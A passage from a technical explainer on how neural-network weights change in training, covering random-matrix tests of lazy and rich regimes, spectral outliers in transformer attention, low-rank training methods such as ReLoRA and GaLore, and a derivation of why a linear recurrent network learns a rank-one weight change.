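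The K directions still matter. As a rough model, suppose each unit is active on a random half of the examples. Then bₖ(x) is an average over all examples plus a deviation that differs between examples. The average accounts for half of the squared norm of a typical bₖ(x) when one layer of ReLU units lies between the weights and the outputs, and a quarter when there are two. The average is the same for every example, so its contributions build up, while the deviations point in many directions and partly cancel. The weight change in a lazy ReLU network should therefore have up to K strong directions and a weaker remainder spread over many directions.

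Baker and colleagues saw this kind of softening in small networks with a two-unit bottleneck in the middle. They varied the slope of the activation function for negative inputs from zero (a ReLU) to one (a linear unit). ReLU units restored part of the gradient rank that the bottleneck had removed, and the rank returned to the bottleneck's limit as the units became linear. Their rank estimate included every singular value above the computer's rounding error, so weak directions counted as much as strong ones. The two rank-one terms that Sonthalia and colleagues found in the gradients of two-layer networks dominate under both the scaling that produces lazy training and the one that produces feature learning.

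### How Thamm and colleagues made a network lazy

The network takes 3,072 pixel values from an image in the CIFAR-10 dataset, passes them through three hidden layers of 512 ReLU units each, and has ten outputs, one per class. Thamm and colleagues trained it for 100 passes over the data with SGD and momentum, in batches of 32. They did not use weight decay, which would have added a multiple of W0 to ΔW.

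To control laziness, they multiplied the network's outputs by a number α before computing the class probabilities and divided the loss by α², a method introduced by Chizat and colleagues. If h is the original output and ℓ the loss, the gradient of ℓ(αh)/α² with respect to the weights is (1/α) · ℓ′(αh) · ∇h. Each step therefore moves the weights by about 1/α of the usual amount, while the scaled output changes at about its normal speed.

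Chizat and colleagues subtract the network's starting output, so the scaled network initially outputs zero. Thamm and colleagues' formula does not include this subtraction, so at α = 5 their network starts with random outputs five times as large as usual, which training has to undo.

Thamm and colleagues checked laziness by comparing the accuracy of the network with that of its linear approximation around the starting weights of one layer. For the second hidden layer, the approximation did much worse than the full network when α was below 1 and about equally well when α was above 1. They call α = 1 typical learning because it lies about midway between the regimes. The degree of laziness differed between layers. The first layer tended towards the rich regime, the third was closer to lazy, and the output layer was lazy at every α.

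An α of 5 is also mild compared with the 10 million that Chizat and colleagues used. At that value, a widened VGG-type image network reached 61.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 89.7% with standard training. Lazy training reduced accuracy much less for Thamm and colleagues, whose fully connected network reached only 55.2% at its best.

### Testing a matrix for randomness

Thamm and colleagues treated randomness as the hypothesis to reject. They compared each matrix with several predictions of random matrix theory.

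The simplest test compares the singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has no adjustable parameters for an untrained matrix. For trained matrices, Thamm and colleagues fitted a modified version, taking the lower edge from the data and adjusting the upper edge and the variance. A good fit shows that the bulk has the right shape, but agreement with the original law would be stronger evidence.

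The spacing test looks at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. It starts by rescaling the values so that the average gap is 1 everywhere, a step called unfolding. In a large random matrix the gaps then follow the Wigner surmise,

P(s) = (πs/2) · exp(−πs²/4).

Small gaps are rare under this formula because the singular values of a random matrix repel each other. Only 0.8% of gaps are shorter than 0.1, compared with 9.5% for points scattered independently. Unlike the Marchenko–Pastur law, the spacing formula holds for a wide range of random matrices, whatever the overall shape of their spectrum.

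The number variance extends the comparison to longer distances by measuring how much the count of rescaled singular values varies between windows of length l. It equals l for independent points but grows only with the logarithm of l for a random matrix, reaching about 0.9 at l = 10.

The last test examines the singular vectors. In a random matrix of width m, the entries of a singular vector follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, which is 0.044 for m = 512. Thamm and colleagues compared each vector's entries with this Gaussian using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value is the chance that Gaussian entries would show a gap at least as large. They averaged the p-values over 15 neighbouring vectors. This average is about 0.5 for random vectors, and a fall towards zero indicates structure.

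### Results for the whole trained matrix

The table gives the results for the matrix of the second hidden layer.

| | Rich (α = 0.5) | Typical (α = 1) | Lazy (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 52.7% | 55.2% | 50.4% |
| Gaps between singular values | as in a random matrix | as in a random matrix | as in a random matrix |
| Number variance | as in a random matrix | as in a random matrix | as in a random matrix |
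| Singular value spectrum | many large values above the bulk | some large values above the bulk | almost unchanged by training |
| Non-random singular vectors | at the largest and smallest singular values | at the largest singular values | none |

The accuracy differences are larger than the variation between runs. Three typical networks with different random starts reached 54.7%, 55.1% and 55.2%.

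Neither the gaps nor the number variance distinguished the regimes. Even the rich network passed both tests, although its spectrum had changed visibly. These tests are not expected to detect a low-rank change. A change of rank r can move each singular value past at most r of its neighbours, so it leaves the order in the bulk nearly intact. Ten outliers affect only about ten of the 511 gaps, or 2%, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 511 gaps rejects at the 5% level only if the cumulative distribution is off by about six percentage points. Passing the spacing test therefore shows that most singular values still behave like those of a random matrix, but it does not show whether there is a low-rank part.

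The spectrum and the singular vectors did differ between the regimes. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2024) point out in *Random Matrix Theory Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* that comparing a single trained matrix with random-matrix predictions thus indicates how lazily its layer learned, without the computationally demanding linear approximation. But for the lazy network, the comparison does not indicate what the layer learned, or even that it learned anything.

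### How large a change must be to show in W

The outlier threshold from the previous sections determines how much the lazy network's weights could change without producing an outlier. Thamm and colleagues drew the starting weights with the Glorot scheme, which gives the entries of a 512×512 matrix a variance of 1/512. The random singular values then run from 0 to 2, and an added rank-one matrix produces an outlier only if its singular value exceeds 1. The energy of W0 is 512, so its size, the square root of the energy, is 22.6. A rank-one change can therefore be up to 4.4% of the size of W0 without producing an outlier, and a change spread equally over ten directions can be up to 14%.

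This threshold assumes that the added directions are unrelated to W0, which is more reasonable for a lazy network than for one that learns features. The activations a(x) depend on the layers below, and the slopes bₖ(x) depend on the layer's own starting weights mainly through which units are active.

Raising α shrinks the change until it falls below the threshold. If the 1/α rule held exactly, a direction with singular value 4 at α = 1 would have singular value 0.8 at α = 5, and its outlier would disappear into the bulk. Lauditi and colleagues find the same dependence in their theory of deep linear networks, where training produces one outlier per output and the strength of the outliers scales with a richness parameter that goes to zero in the lazy limit.

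The vector test can miss a small number of non-random vectors. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) found that the 15-vector averages for random matrices fluctuate around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. One clearly non-random vector in a window of 15 lowers the average only to about 0.47. It takes more than three such vectors in the same window to lower the average by more than two standard deviations. A direction below the outlier threshold does not produce even one such vector, because it is spread thinly over many singular vectors in the bulk.

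### Results for the weight change

Thamm and colleagues therefore subtracted W0 and repeated the tests on ΔW for each of the three hidden layers of the lazy network. The gaps still followed the Wigner surmise and the number variance still grew logarithmically, but the p-values now fell for the vectors with the largest singular values, as they had for the whole of W in typical learning. They conclude that ΔW consists of a random bulk and a low-rank part that encodes the relevant information.

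Training must have produced the random bulk in ΔW, since the subtraction removed W0. One possible source is the random choice of batches. Park and Favoni (2024) model SGD with a Langevin equation, which combines a steady force with random noise. But in a linearised network, the choice of batches affects only the numbers cₖ(x), because the vectors are fixed. If the layers above were linear, ΔW would have rank at most ten no matter how noisy the batches were. A bulk that fills hundreds of directions in a lazy network has to come from the differences between ReLU patterns, or from the network's departures from its linear approximation.

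The singular values of ΔW also did not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, though the gaps between them looked random. This is probably because the law assumes independent entries of equal variance, while in the formula for ΔW every row is a combination of the same activations a(x), which vary much more along some directions than others. So the noise baselines for stable rank and energy rank, which assume a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, don't describe this bulk.

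### What is missing from the evidence

The tests show that ΔW has structure at the top of its spectrum, but not how many directions that structure involves or how much of the network's performance depends on them. Thamm and colleagues report no stable rank or energy rank for ΔW, and they did not test the network with ΔW truncated to a lower rank, as Schuessler and colleagues did for recurrent networks. The p-values for ΔW are averages over 30 vectors, so a visible dip probably reflects several non-random vectors, but the dip alone doesn't show how many.

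In the one experiment on what the change does, resetting the second hidden layer to its starting weights and leaving the other layers as trained lowered the lazy network's test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. The reset cuts that layer's ΔW to rank zero, so with a tolerance of nine percentage points, the functional rank of the change would be zero. This makes the layer a poor place to look for a low-rank code. Most of what the network learned must be in the other layers, the first of which was the least lazy. The 8.1-point drop is not a clean measure of the layer's contribution, because the other layers had trained alongside it and depended on its output.

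A matrix can also pass a randomness test and still contain information. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to copy a "teacher" network with random weights. A perfect copy has the teacher's weights, which pass every test even though they determine everything the network computes. Subtracting W0 does not reveal this information, since the difference between two independent random matrices is also a random matrix. Thamm and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to tasks such as image classification, where they believe a low-rank matrix can hold the rule that the network learns.

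Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, come closer to a functional test. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units in both the rich and lazy regimes, using 2,048 features from a pretrained image network as input. The effective rank of the first-layer weight matrix W fell sharply by the end of training in the rich regime but stayed high throughout in the lazy regime.

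They then searched for a small set of input directions that determined the lazy network's answers. To test a set, they built inputs that combined one image's components along those directions with the rest of another image, and checked which image's label the network gave.

| Dataset | Directions, rich network | Directions, lazy network | Lazy accuracy, normal inputs | Lazy accuracy, label of the image supplying the directions | Lazy accuracy, label of the image supplying the rest |
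|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette | 1 | 1 | 92.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Ten-class Imagenette | 10 | 15 | 80.0% | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6 | 90.5% | 89.7% | 62.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 2 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 49.8% |

Imagenette contains photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, Waterbirds shows birds against land or water, and each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. The lazy network's answers depended on a handful of directions out of 2,048, but its weight matrix W showed no sign of low rank. We would expect this if W were the sum of a large random W0 and a small change ΔW with a few important directions. The evidence is indirect because Morwani and colleagues measured the rank of W, not ΔW. They also identified the lazy network's directions with an optimisation designed to find exactly this kind of dependence.

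### The group's later work

In the 2022 study that measured the fluctuations of the vector test, Staats and colleagues reduced the rank of the weight matrices W, not of the changes ΔW, and the networks were not lazy. They set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measured accuracy. With correct labels, the largest singular values accounted for nearly all of the accuracy. In one convolutional layer, training accuracy held up until they had removed about 90% of the singular values.

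When the network was trained on random labels, which it can only memorise, removing more than 30% of the same layer's singular values sharply reduced accuracy. The memorised labels were stored mainly in the intermediate singular values, whose vectors looked random in the test. So a bulk that looks random can contain much of what a network has learned about its training examples, and the same may be true of the bulk in the lazy ΔW.

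The group also revised its 2022 conclusion that small singular values contribute nothing to training or test performance. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined three pretrained language models, BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Some matrices had singular values both below and above the random band, and the corresponding singular vectors overlapped strongly with the main directions of the layer's activations. The attention output matrices stayed close to the random prediction. Removing the small singular values from a fine-tuned model hurt its performance significantly. The rich classifier had already shown structure among its smallest singular values, so the idea that only the largest singular values carry information fits the typical image classifiers better than it fits rich or large networks.

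### Lazy training has no preference for low rank

Theory seems to contradict the idea that lazy training produces low-rank changes. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, studied a network of two linear layers, which computes Ax with A = W₂W₁. It has d inputs, d outputs and w hidden units, and the starting weights have variance σ². The task is to recover a low-rank matrix A* from a noisy copy A* + E. In the lazy regime the solution after t steps is

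A(t) = (A* + E) + p(t) · (A(0) − (A* + E)), with p(t) = (1 − 4ησ²w/d²)^t,

where η is the learning rate. A single factor p(t) applies to every direction, so the network fits the noise exactly as fast as the signal. Stopping early helps only a little. If A* and E have equal energy and are unrelated, the best stopping time still leaves an error equal to half the energy of A*. Simply cutting A* + E to its five strongest directions would leave about 2%, for a rank-five target with d = 500.

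Outside the lazy regime, strong directions learn faster. Tu and colleagues show that the learning speed along a direction with current strength s is roughly proportional to √(s² + σ⁴w²). The direction is lazy while s is well below σ²w, because its speed stays nearly constant. Once s passes σ²w, the speed grows with s. One network can therefore be lazy along some directions and not along others. In a simulation with a target of rank five, the five largest singular values grew faster once they crossed this threshold, and they reached their final size before the others had grown much. Test error was lowest in the short period after those five had stopped growing and before the others grew. Networks that stay lazy lack this bias towards low rank because their strong directions get no head start.

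The contradiction disappears when we work out what the result implies for the weights. Combining the update rules of Tu and colleagues gives the change in the first layer:

ΔW₁ ≈ W₂(0)ᵀ(A(t) − A(0))/(2σ²w).

With w at least d, this matrix has the same rank as A(t) − A(0), the change in what the network computes, so in lazy training the task determines its rank. The rank is full if the target is noisy or if training has to undo a random starting output. The number of outputs also limits the rank, but that limit has no effect here because this network has as many outputs as inputs. It matters a great deal in the classifier of Thamm and colleagues, which has ten outputs and layers 512 units wide, even though the ReLU units weaken it.

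A weight change can therefore have a few strong directions even if training does not favor low-rank solutions. If a lazy network has ten outputs and linear layers above the weights being studied, their ΔW has rank at most ten even when the training labels are random and follow no rule. Staats and colleagues found something similar in the non-lazy networks they trained in 2022. Shuffling 40% of the labels barely raised the p-values at the largest singular values, and shuffling all of them raised the p-values only somewhat. A few strong directions in the weight change of a ten-class classifier are thus poor evidence that the network has found a simple rule in its data.

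## Does the picture of random weights plus a low-rank change survive longer training from scratch?

In a lazy network the random starting weights W0 hardly move, so they still dominate the final matrix W. A language model also starts from random weights, but it trains for many thousands of steps on billions of tokens, and its weights can move much further. Training could reshape the random bulk until it no longer looks random, or the weight change ΔW could come to include too many directions to count as low rank. Most of the evidence on transformers, the networks behind language models, concerns W rather than ΔW, so it is more informative about the bulk than about the change.

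### The dispute over heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney argued in 2021 that the picture of a bulk with a few outliers fits only smaller or older networks. They reported that in state-of-the-art networks the squared singular values λ have a power-law tail, with density falling off as λ^(−α). This tail extends from the bulk to the largest value without an edge, as in random matrices whose entries are occasionally very large, so any line between random bulk and learned outliers would be arbitrary.

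Thamm and colleagues tested the power-law claim on eight layers from four image classifiers. They used the Hill estimator, which tracks the slope of the tail on a log-log plot, where a power law has a constant slope. They also compared each fitted power law with 2,500 synthetic samples and with a power law that has an exponential cut-off.

Six of the eight layers failed. The two that passed were a convolutional layer in a small network and the last layer of AlexNet, an older photo classifier. One of the six was the last layer of VGG19, a large photo classifier. There, the comparison with synthetic samples did not quite rule out the plain power law (p = 0.059), but a power law with a cut-off fitted much better.

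These failures don't restore the simple picture of random weights plus a low-rank change. Thamm and colleagues still call the tails heavy, and deny only that a single exponent generally describes them. A broad tail of any shape makes it hard to say where the learned directions begin. The gaps between singular values passed the spacing test in all nine dense layers of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, none of which is a transformer. That result doesn't settle the matter, because the test does not depend on the shape of the spectrum.

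### Transformer matrices do not all behave alike

Strong directions appear early in language-model pretraining. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the stable rank of the attention matrices drops sharply at the start of training and then levels off. The data affect how far it falls. When the model trains first on formal logical derivations, the stable rank keeps falling throughout that stage, but it soon levels off on other synthetic data.

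Staats and colleagues followed one transformer, Pythia, through its published pretraining checkpoints. After 1,000 updates, the leading singular vectors of every type of matrix already overlapped with the main directions of the layer's activations. The overlap then grew in the attention query, key and value matrices but faded in the attention-output matrices. A block near the output developed many more large singular values than a block near the input.

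The fit is just as uneven within a single trained vision transformer. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, fitted the Marchenko-Pastur law to two of its matrices. In one, 99.7% of the spectrum belonged to the random-like bulk and the fit was nearly perfect, while in the other the bulk was 73% and the fit was poor. They describe "random part plus low-rank signal" as a modelling device and do not claim that it holds for whole transformers.

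### Removing the outliers, removing the bulk

A spectrum alone doesn't show which directions the network uses. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, measured the attention matrices of eleven pretrained transformers, then deleted parts of the matrices in four of the models. They set to zero either all the outliers or a random selection of directions from the bulk. Without further training, they retested the models on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

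| Model | Directions removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | all outliers (34% of directions) | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| LLaMA-1-7B | random part of bulk (27%) | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | random part of bulk (27%) | 76.0 → 73.7 | 45.8 → 35.8 | 79.0 → 77.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | random part of bulk (36%) | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
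| LLaMA-3-8B | random part of bulk, value matrices only (21%) | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |
| Guessing | | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Without its outliers, Mistral scores close to chance. Removing part of the bulk barely affects the first two LLaMA models on HellaSwag and PIQA, but it lowers their MMLU scores by 6 to 13 points. Those models had originally scored only 10 and 21 points above chance on MMLU, so they lose between 48% and 62% of that margin.

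The outliers make up 34% of all directions, a large share, mostly because the threshold is too low. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level from the median squared singular value, using a formula they describe as approximate. For a square matrix, it puts the edge of the noise at 1.41 times the median singular value, but the true edge for pure noise is 2.48 times the median. By the quarter-ellipse law, the rule would label 31% of the directions in a pure noise matrix as outliers, or about 1,290 out of 4,096. In LLaMA-2, Dewage and colleagues counted an average of 1,519 outliers in the query matrices and 1,392 in the value matrices. Those outliers held 88% and 79% of the energy, while the directions labeled as outliers in pure noise would hold 72%.

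The Mistral test removed the strongest third of the directions, along with most of the energy. The model's collapse shows that it needs something in that third, but not that a small number of directions is enough. The loose threshold probably also explains much of a disagreement with Staats and colleagues, who found almost no outliers in the attention-output matrices of a Llama model. Dewage and colleagues count about 1,490 per layer in the same matrices of a closely related model.

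The controls are also limited. Dewage and colleagues removed outliers from one model and bulk directions from others, so no model went through both versions of the test on all its attention matrices. Each bulk result comes from a single random selection, and they acknowledge that a fuller study would average over several. This matters most for the strangest result, in which LLaMA-3's MMLU score collapsed when they removed 7,013 value directions but fell only 5.4 points when they removed 47,676 bulk directions from its attention-output matrices.

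Even a well-replicated MMLU loss would not prove that training had stored anything in the bulk, because later layers learn to use whatever earlier layers pass on, including the output of a purely random matrix. Staats and colleagues showed this by training an image classifier with its first two weight matrices frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% when every layer trained. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two matrices. The frozen network fell to chance accuracy, while the fully trained one still scored 50%. The bulk in a language model is therefore not disposable, but the MMLU losses could come from removing random directions that the rest of the network learned to use.

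The overlap with activations is better evidence that training changes the weights outside the top of the spectrum. In Pythia's feed-forward matrices, the vectors with the smallest singular values had no overlap with the activations at the start of pretraining but began to overlap with them late in pretraining. Staats and colleagues also removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type. The largest tenth always mattered most, but in the feed-forward matrices the smallest tenth mattered more than those in the middle.

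They point to the shape of the matrices. A square random matrix has many singular values near zero, whereas those of a rectangular one all start well above zero, so training can make a direction stand out by shrinking its singular value. This is compatible with a low-rank ΔW, because a single outer product that partly cancels one of W0's singular directions would shrink the corresponding singular value.

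Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values either before or after fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed within the variation between five runs when they removed them before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they removed them afterward. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the directions with small singular values. The difference could also arise because only removal before fine-tuning gave the model a chance to repair the damage.

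Berlyand and colleagues tried to use the noise edge directly to compress a vision transformer with 85.1% accuracy. They zeroed weights in rounds, with brief fine-tuning after each. With 70% of the weights removed, accuracy was 71.5% for a method that targets everything below the edge and 67.4% for simply dropping the smallest weights. It was 77.9% for a method that used the edge only to decide how much to cut from each layer, and then restored the most useful weights. The edge is therefore useful for judging how much of each layer can be cut, but a poor guide to which directions can be removed.

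### The signs of the starting weights

The signs of the weights in W0 partly survive long training. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, trained a transformer from scratch and counted the weights whose sign differed from the starting sign. The share rose early in training but stayed well below 50%, the value expected if the final signs were unrelated to the starting ones.

Their explanation is that a weight must cross zero to change sign, so with small steps it must first enter a narrow zone around zero. Suppose the probability that a weight ever enters this zone is at most h, and the probability that it returns after leaving is at most g. Then, apart from rare oversized steps, the probability of k or more lasting sign changes is at most h·g^(k−1). Sakai and Ichikawa estimated h and g for models with about 30 million to over 10 billion weights. Both estimates fell steadily with model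 size, and g was close to zero in the largest models.

Signs inherited from initialization make W hard to compress. In three pretrained networks, including the language model TinyLlama, the matrix of signs had nearly the same singular values as a matrix of random signs. Low-rank approximations of the sign matrix and of W were about equally poor. The matrix of absolute values was much easier to approximate, partly because all its entries are positive. Even when W is Gaussian noise, a rank-one matrix with equal entries captures 64% of the energy in the absolute values.

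Sakai and Ichikawa provide stronger evidence than the comparison of spectra by also changing the starting signs. They took the signs from a random matrix of rank two and discouraged weights from approaching zero early in training. Only about one weight in a thousand then changed sign per step, and the trained sign matrix was far easier to compress. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) rose by only about one point. A random sign pattern therefore comes mostly from W0, and the network performs nearly as well without it.

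Sign persistence is a weak measure of how far the weights have moved, though, because most signs can survive even when ΔW is larger than W0. If W0 is Gaussian and each weight receives an independent Gaussian change t times as large, the share of flipped signs is arctan(t)/π. A change as large as W0 flips 25% of the signs, and one twice as large flips 35%. The signs also don't determine the rank of ΔW, since both rank-one and full-rank changes can preserve most of them.

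### Many low-rank steps can add up to a high-rank change

Other experiments test the low-rank part of the picture by forcing the change to be low-rank. Low-rank changes can add up to a high-rank change if they point in different directions, as the gradients of ordinary training do when they rotate. *ReLoRA* (Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this fact. The method trains a LoRA pair of thin matrices on top of frozen weights, adds their product to those weights, and restarts with a fresh pair. The results below are for a language model with 130 million parameters and LoRA rank 128.

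| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LoRA from random weights | 34.17 |
| LoRA with restarts only | 34.25 |
| Restarts, optimiser reset and adjusted learning rate | 29.77 |
| Ordinary training for the first quarter, then LoRA | 25.46 |
| Ordinary training for the first quarter, then full ReLoRA | 25.04 |
| Ordinary training throughout | 23.65 |

Restarts alone did not help, because Adam's running averages still pointed along the old directions and each new pair of matrices grew into the same subspace as the last. Restarts improved the result only when Lialin and colleagues also erased most of those averages and raised the learning rate gradually from zero after each restart.

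The first quarter of ordinary training helped far more than the restarts. A model that stopped there had a perplexity of 27.03, better than any run that was low-rank from the start. After that warm start, restarts improved perplexity by only 0.42. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they improved it more, from 18.23 to 17.27, while full training reached 16.83.

Lialin and colleagues also compared the singular values of ΔW. They measured ΔW from the warm-start checkpoint, so the spectra leave out the earlier change from the random weights. LoRA's ΔW had a few very large singular values and mostly zeros. ReLoRA's had many of moderate size, more like those of full training. But ReLoRA's ΔW came from three stages of rank 128, so its rank couldn't exceed 384 in matrices 1,024 wide.

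Some of the same group later compared several such methods without the warm start. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained one model with each method at each of three sizes.

| Method | What has low rank | 60M | 130M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | nothing | 34.12 | 25.09 | 19.43 |
| GaLore | each update | 34.91 | 25.62 | 19.87 |
| Fira | the optimiser's running averages | 31.13 | 23.18 | 17.40 |
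| CoLA | each layer, as two thin matrices with a nonlinear step between | 33.47 | 25.79 | 19.58 |
| SLTrain | one part of W, next to a sparse part | 35.71 | 26.48 | 20.64 |
| ReLoRA | the change between restarts | 42.76 | 35.88 | 29.99 |

GaLore projects every gradient onto a low-rank subspace, but it came within one point of full training at all three sizes. Of the methods compared, its total change from the first saved checkpoint to the last also had the spectrum closest to full training's. This is the clearest evidence that low-rank steps can add up to a high-rank change. ReLoRA, which confines each stage of training to its own subspace, did poorly. This suggests that the subspace has to change more often than it does in ReLoRA, or that early training needs more directions than one stage allows.

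Ordinary training usually does not take low-rank steps. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) measured the rank of the first update and found that it depended on batch size with SGD but was high with Adam at every batch size tested.

*Taming Momentum* (2026) goes further and states that pretraining from random weights requires full-rank updates. The evidence that such updates are necessary is weaker than the evidence that they occur. *Bi-Phase Training* cites a 2024 result by Huh and colleagues in which LoRA matched full training from scratch once its rank equalled the maximum possible, so the limit on rank, not the factored form, explains LoRA's worse results at lower ranks. But CoLA, which keeps a permanent bottleneck in every layer it replaces, beat full training at the smallest size and came within 0.15 points of it at the largest. High-rank changes may just be how dense matrices learn from a random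 start, in which case a different architecture could learn nearly as much with far fewer directions per layer.

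## Why does a linear recurrent network learn a rank-one change?

Language models trained from random weights usually develop a high-rank weight change ΔW. The recurrent networks of Schuessler and colleagues also start from dense random matrices, but they need only a few directions of ΔW for each task. Their tasks are much smaller, with one to four inputs and one or two outputs. For the simplest case, a network of linear units with one input and one output, Schuessler and colleagues worked out how ΔW grows during training and why a single direction dominates.

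### A recurrent network and its linear version

A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix again and again. Each of its N units has an activity level, and the list x of these levels changes over a trial according to

dx/dt = −x + Wφ(x) + √N · m · u(t).

The first term makes activity decay. The second passes each unit's activity through a nonlinear function φ and feeds it back to the other units through the N×N matrix W. The third adds an outside signal u(t), which the input vector m distributes over the units. The output is z = wᵀφ(x)/√N, where w is the read-out vector. In this section, m and w always refer to these vectors. Their entries are random with variance 1/N, so each vector has a length of about one. The starting matrix W0 has independent random entries of variance g²/N, where g sets the strength of the matrix.

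The linear version replaces φ(x) with x. Schuessler and colleagues gave it a very simple task: the input stays at 1, and at the end of a long trial the output should equal a target value ẑ. By then the activity has settled, so dx/dt = 0 and x = Wx + √N · m. Solving for x and applying the read-out gives

z = wᵀ(I − W)⁻¹m,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the feedback, since (I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + …, with one term for each number of trips the signal makes around the network. The activity settles only if the feedback is weak enough, which for the starting matrix means g below 1.

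### One outer product at a time

The loss is L = (ẑ − z)²/2. Training changes only W, by gradient descent with very small steps, so W moves smoothly in training time τ. If W changes by a tiny matrix dW, the output changes by aᵀ · dW · b, where

a = (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹w and b = (I − W)⁻¹m.

The vector b is the settled activity divided by √N. The vector a measures how much a steady push on each unit would move the output. Gradient descent therefore follows

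dW/dτ = (ẑ − z) · abᵀ.

This is the usual outer product of a backward vector and a forward vector. The outer products from separate time steps merge into one because the input is constant and only the settled output counts. The gradient has rank one throughout training, even though W has full rank, because W only turns and stretches the vectors a and b, and a full-rank matrix times a vector is still a vector.

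At the start W = W0, and we can write B = (I − W0)⁻¹. The output is then wᵀBm, which is close to zero because m and w are unrelated random vectors. For 1,024 units and g = 0.6 its typical size is 0.04. The error is therefore nearly ẑ, and to first order in training time the weight change is

ΔW ≈ τ · ẑBᵀwmᵀBᵀ.

ΔW can gain a second direction only because a and b turn as training proceeds.

### Why the second direction comes late

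The turning starts slowly. The growing ΔW feeds back into a and b, so after a short time a ≈ a₀ + τa₁ and b ≈ b₀ + τb₁, where a₀ = Bᵀw and b₀ = Bm are the starting vectors. Adding up the outer products abᵀ from time 0 to τ gives

τa₀b₀ᵀ + (τ²/2)(a₁b₀ᵀ + a₀b₁ᵀ) + (τ³/3)a₁b₁ᵀ.

This matrix is nearly rank one, although it looks like a rank-two matrix. A single outer product built from the average directions over that time, τ(a₀ + τa₁/2)(b₀ + τb₁/2)ᵀ, has the same τ and τ² terms. Its last term is (τ³/4)a₁b₁ᵀ instead of (τ³/3)a₁b₁ᵀ, so the two matrices differ by only (τ³/12)a₁b₁ᵀ. Two vectors that turn slowly together therefore produce almost the same matrix as two vectors that stay fixed at their averages. The error ẑ − z also shrinks during training, and a and b turn in more complicated ways later on, but up to order τ³ these effects change only the dominant rank-one term.

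The strengths of the two directions depend on how much W0 stretches the vectors. Each trip through W0 multiplies a vector's squared length by about g². The contributions of different trips are unrelated, so the squared lengths add, and both a₀ and b₀ have squared length

β = 1 + g² + g⁴ + … = 1/(1 − g²).

With the rescaled training time s = β²τ, Schuessler and colleagues obtained the first two singular values of ΔW to third order:

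σ₁ = (ẑ/β) · [s − s²/2 + (1 + 3.5ẑ²β) · s³/6]

σ₂ = ẑ³s³/12.

All further singular values are zero to this order. The output to first order is z = ẑs, so it reaches its target at about s = 1. The factor ẑ − z is then close to zero, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes, including the part that makes the second direction grow. The change stays close to rank one because one direction grows first and can solve the task alone. If that direction could not solve the task, the error would persist and later directions would keep growing.

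If W0 = 0, the vectors a and b are always combinations of w and m, so ΔW has rank at most two however long training lasts. A random W0 removes this limit, because a and b gain extra factors of B and Bᵀ during training, and each new combination is a new direction. The rank then stays low only because of the timing.

### The case g = 0.6

The table uses the formulas above to compare a random start of strength g = 0.6 with a start from zero, for a target of ẑ = 0.5. For the random start, β = 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.5625.

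| | No random start (g = 0) | Random start (g = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting growth rate of ΔW | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Training time to reach the target, first order | 1 | 0.41 |
| Size of ΔW at that time, first order | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| σ₁ at s = 1, third order | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| σ₂ at s = 1, third order | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The random start cuts the training time by a factor of β², to 41%. The weights grow β times faster, and the change they need is β times smaller because W0 amplifies the effect of ΔW on the output. The second singular value of ΔW is under 4% of the first and accounts for about 0.13% of the matrix's energy.

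The change is also much smaller than the starting matrix. With 1,024 units, W0 has a Frobenius norm of g√N = 19.2, about 60 times that of ΔW. The singular values of W0 run up to 2g = 1.2, so by the half-edge rule a rank-one change unrelated to W0 would need a singular value above 0.6 to produce an outlier in W. ΔW has a singular value of only 0.29, which would be too small to produce one, although ΔW takes the output from zero to its target.

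These numbers take the series slightly beyond the range where it is accurate. At s = 1 the third-order formula gives an output of 0.59, but training in small steps can't take the output past the target of 0.5, where the gradient vanishes. The formula reaches 0.5 at about s = 0.90. Schuessler and colleagues simulated networks of 1,024 units, and the theory closely matched the loss and the two singular values for most of training. One singular value dominated, and cutting ΔW to rank one did not raise the loss, so its functional rank was 1.

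### Shuffling the starting weights

The random matrix W0 produces almost no output of its own, so it would be easy to treat it as a passive background to ΔW. The first-order formula rules this out. The output that the change produces is

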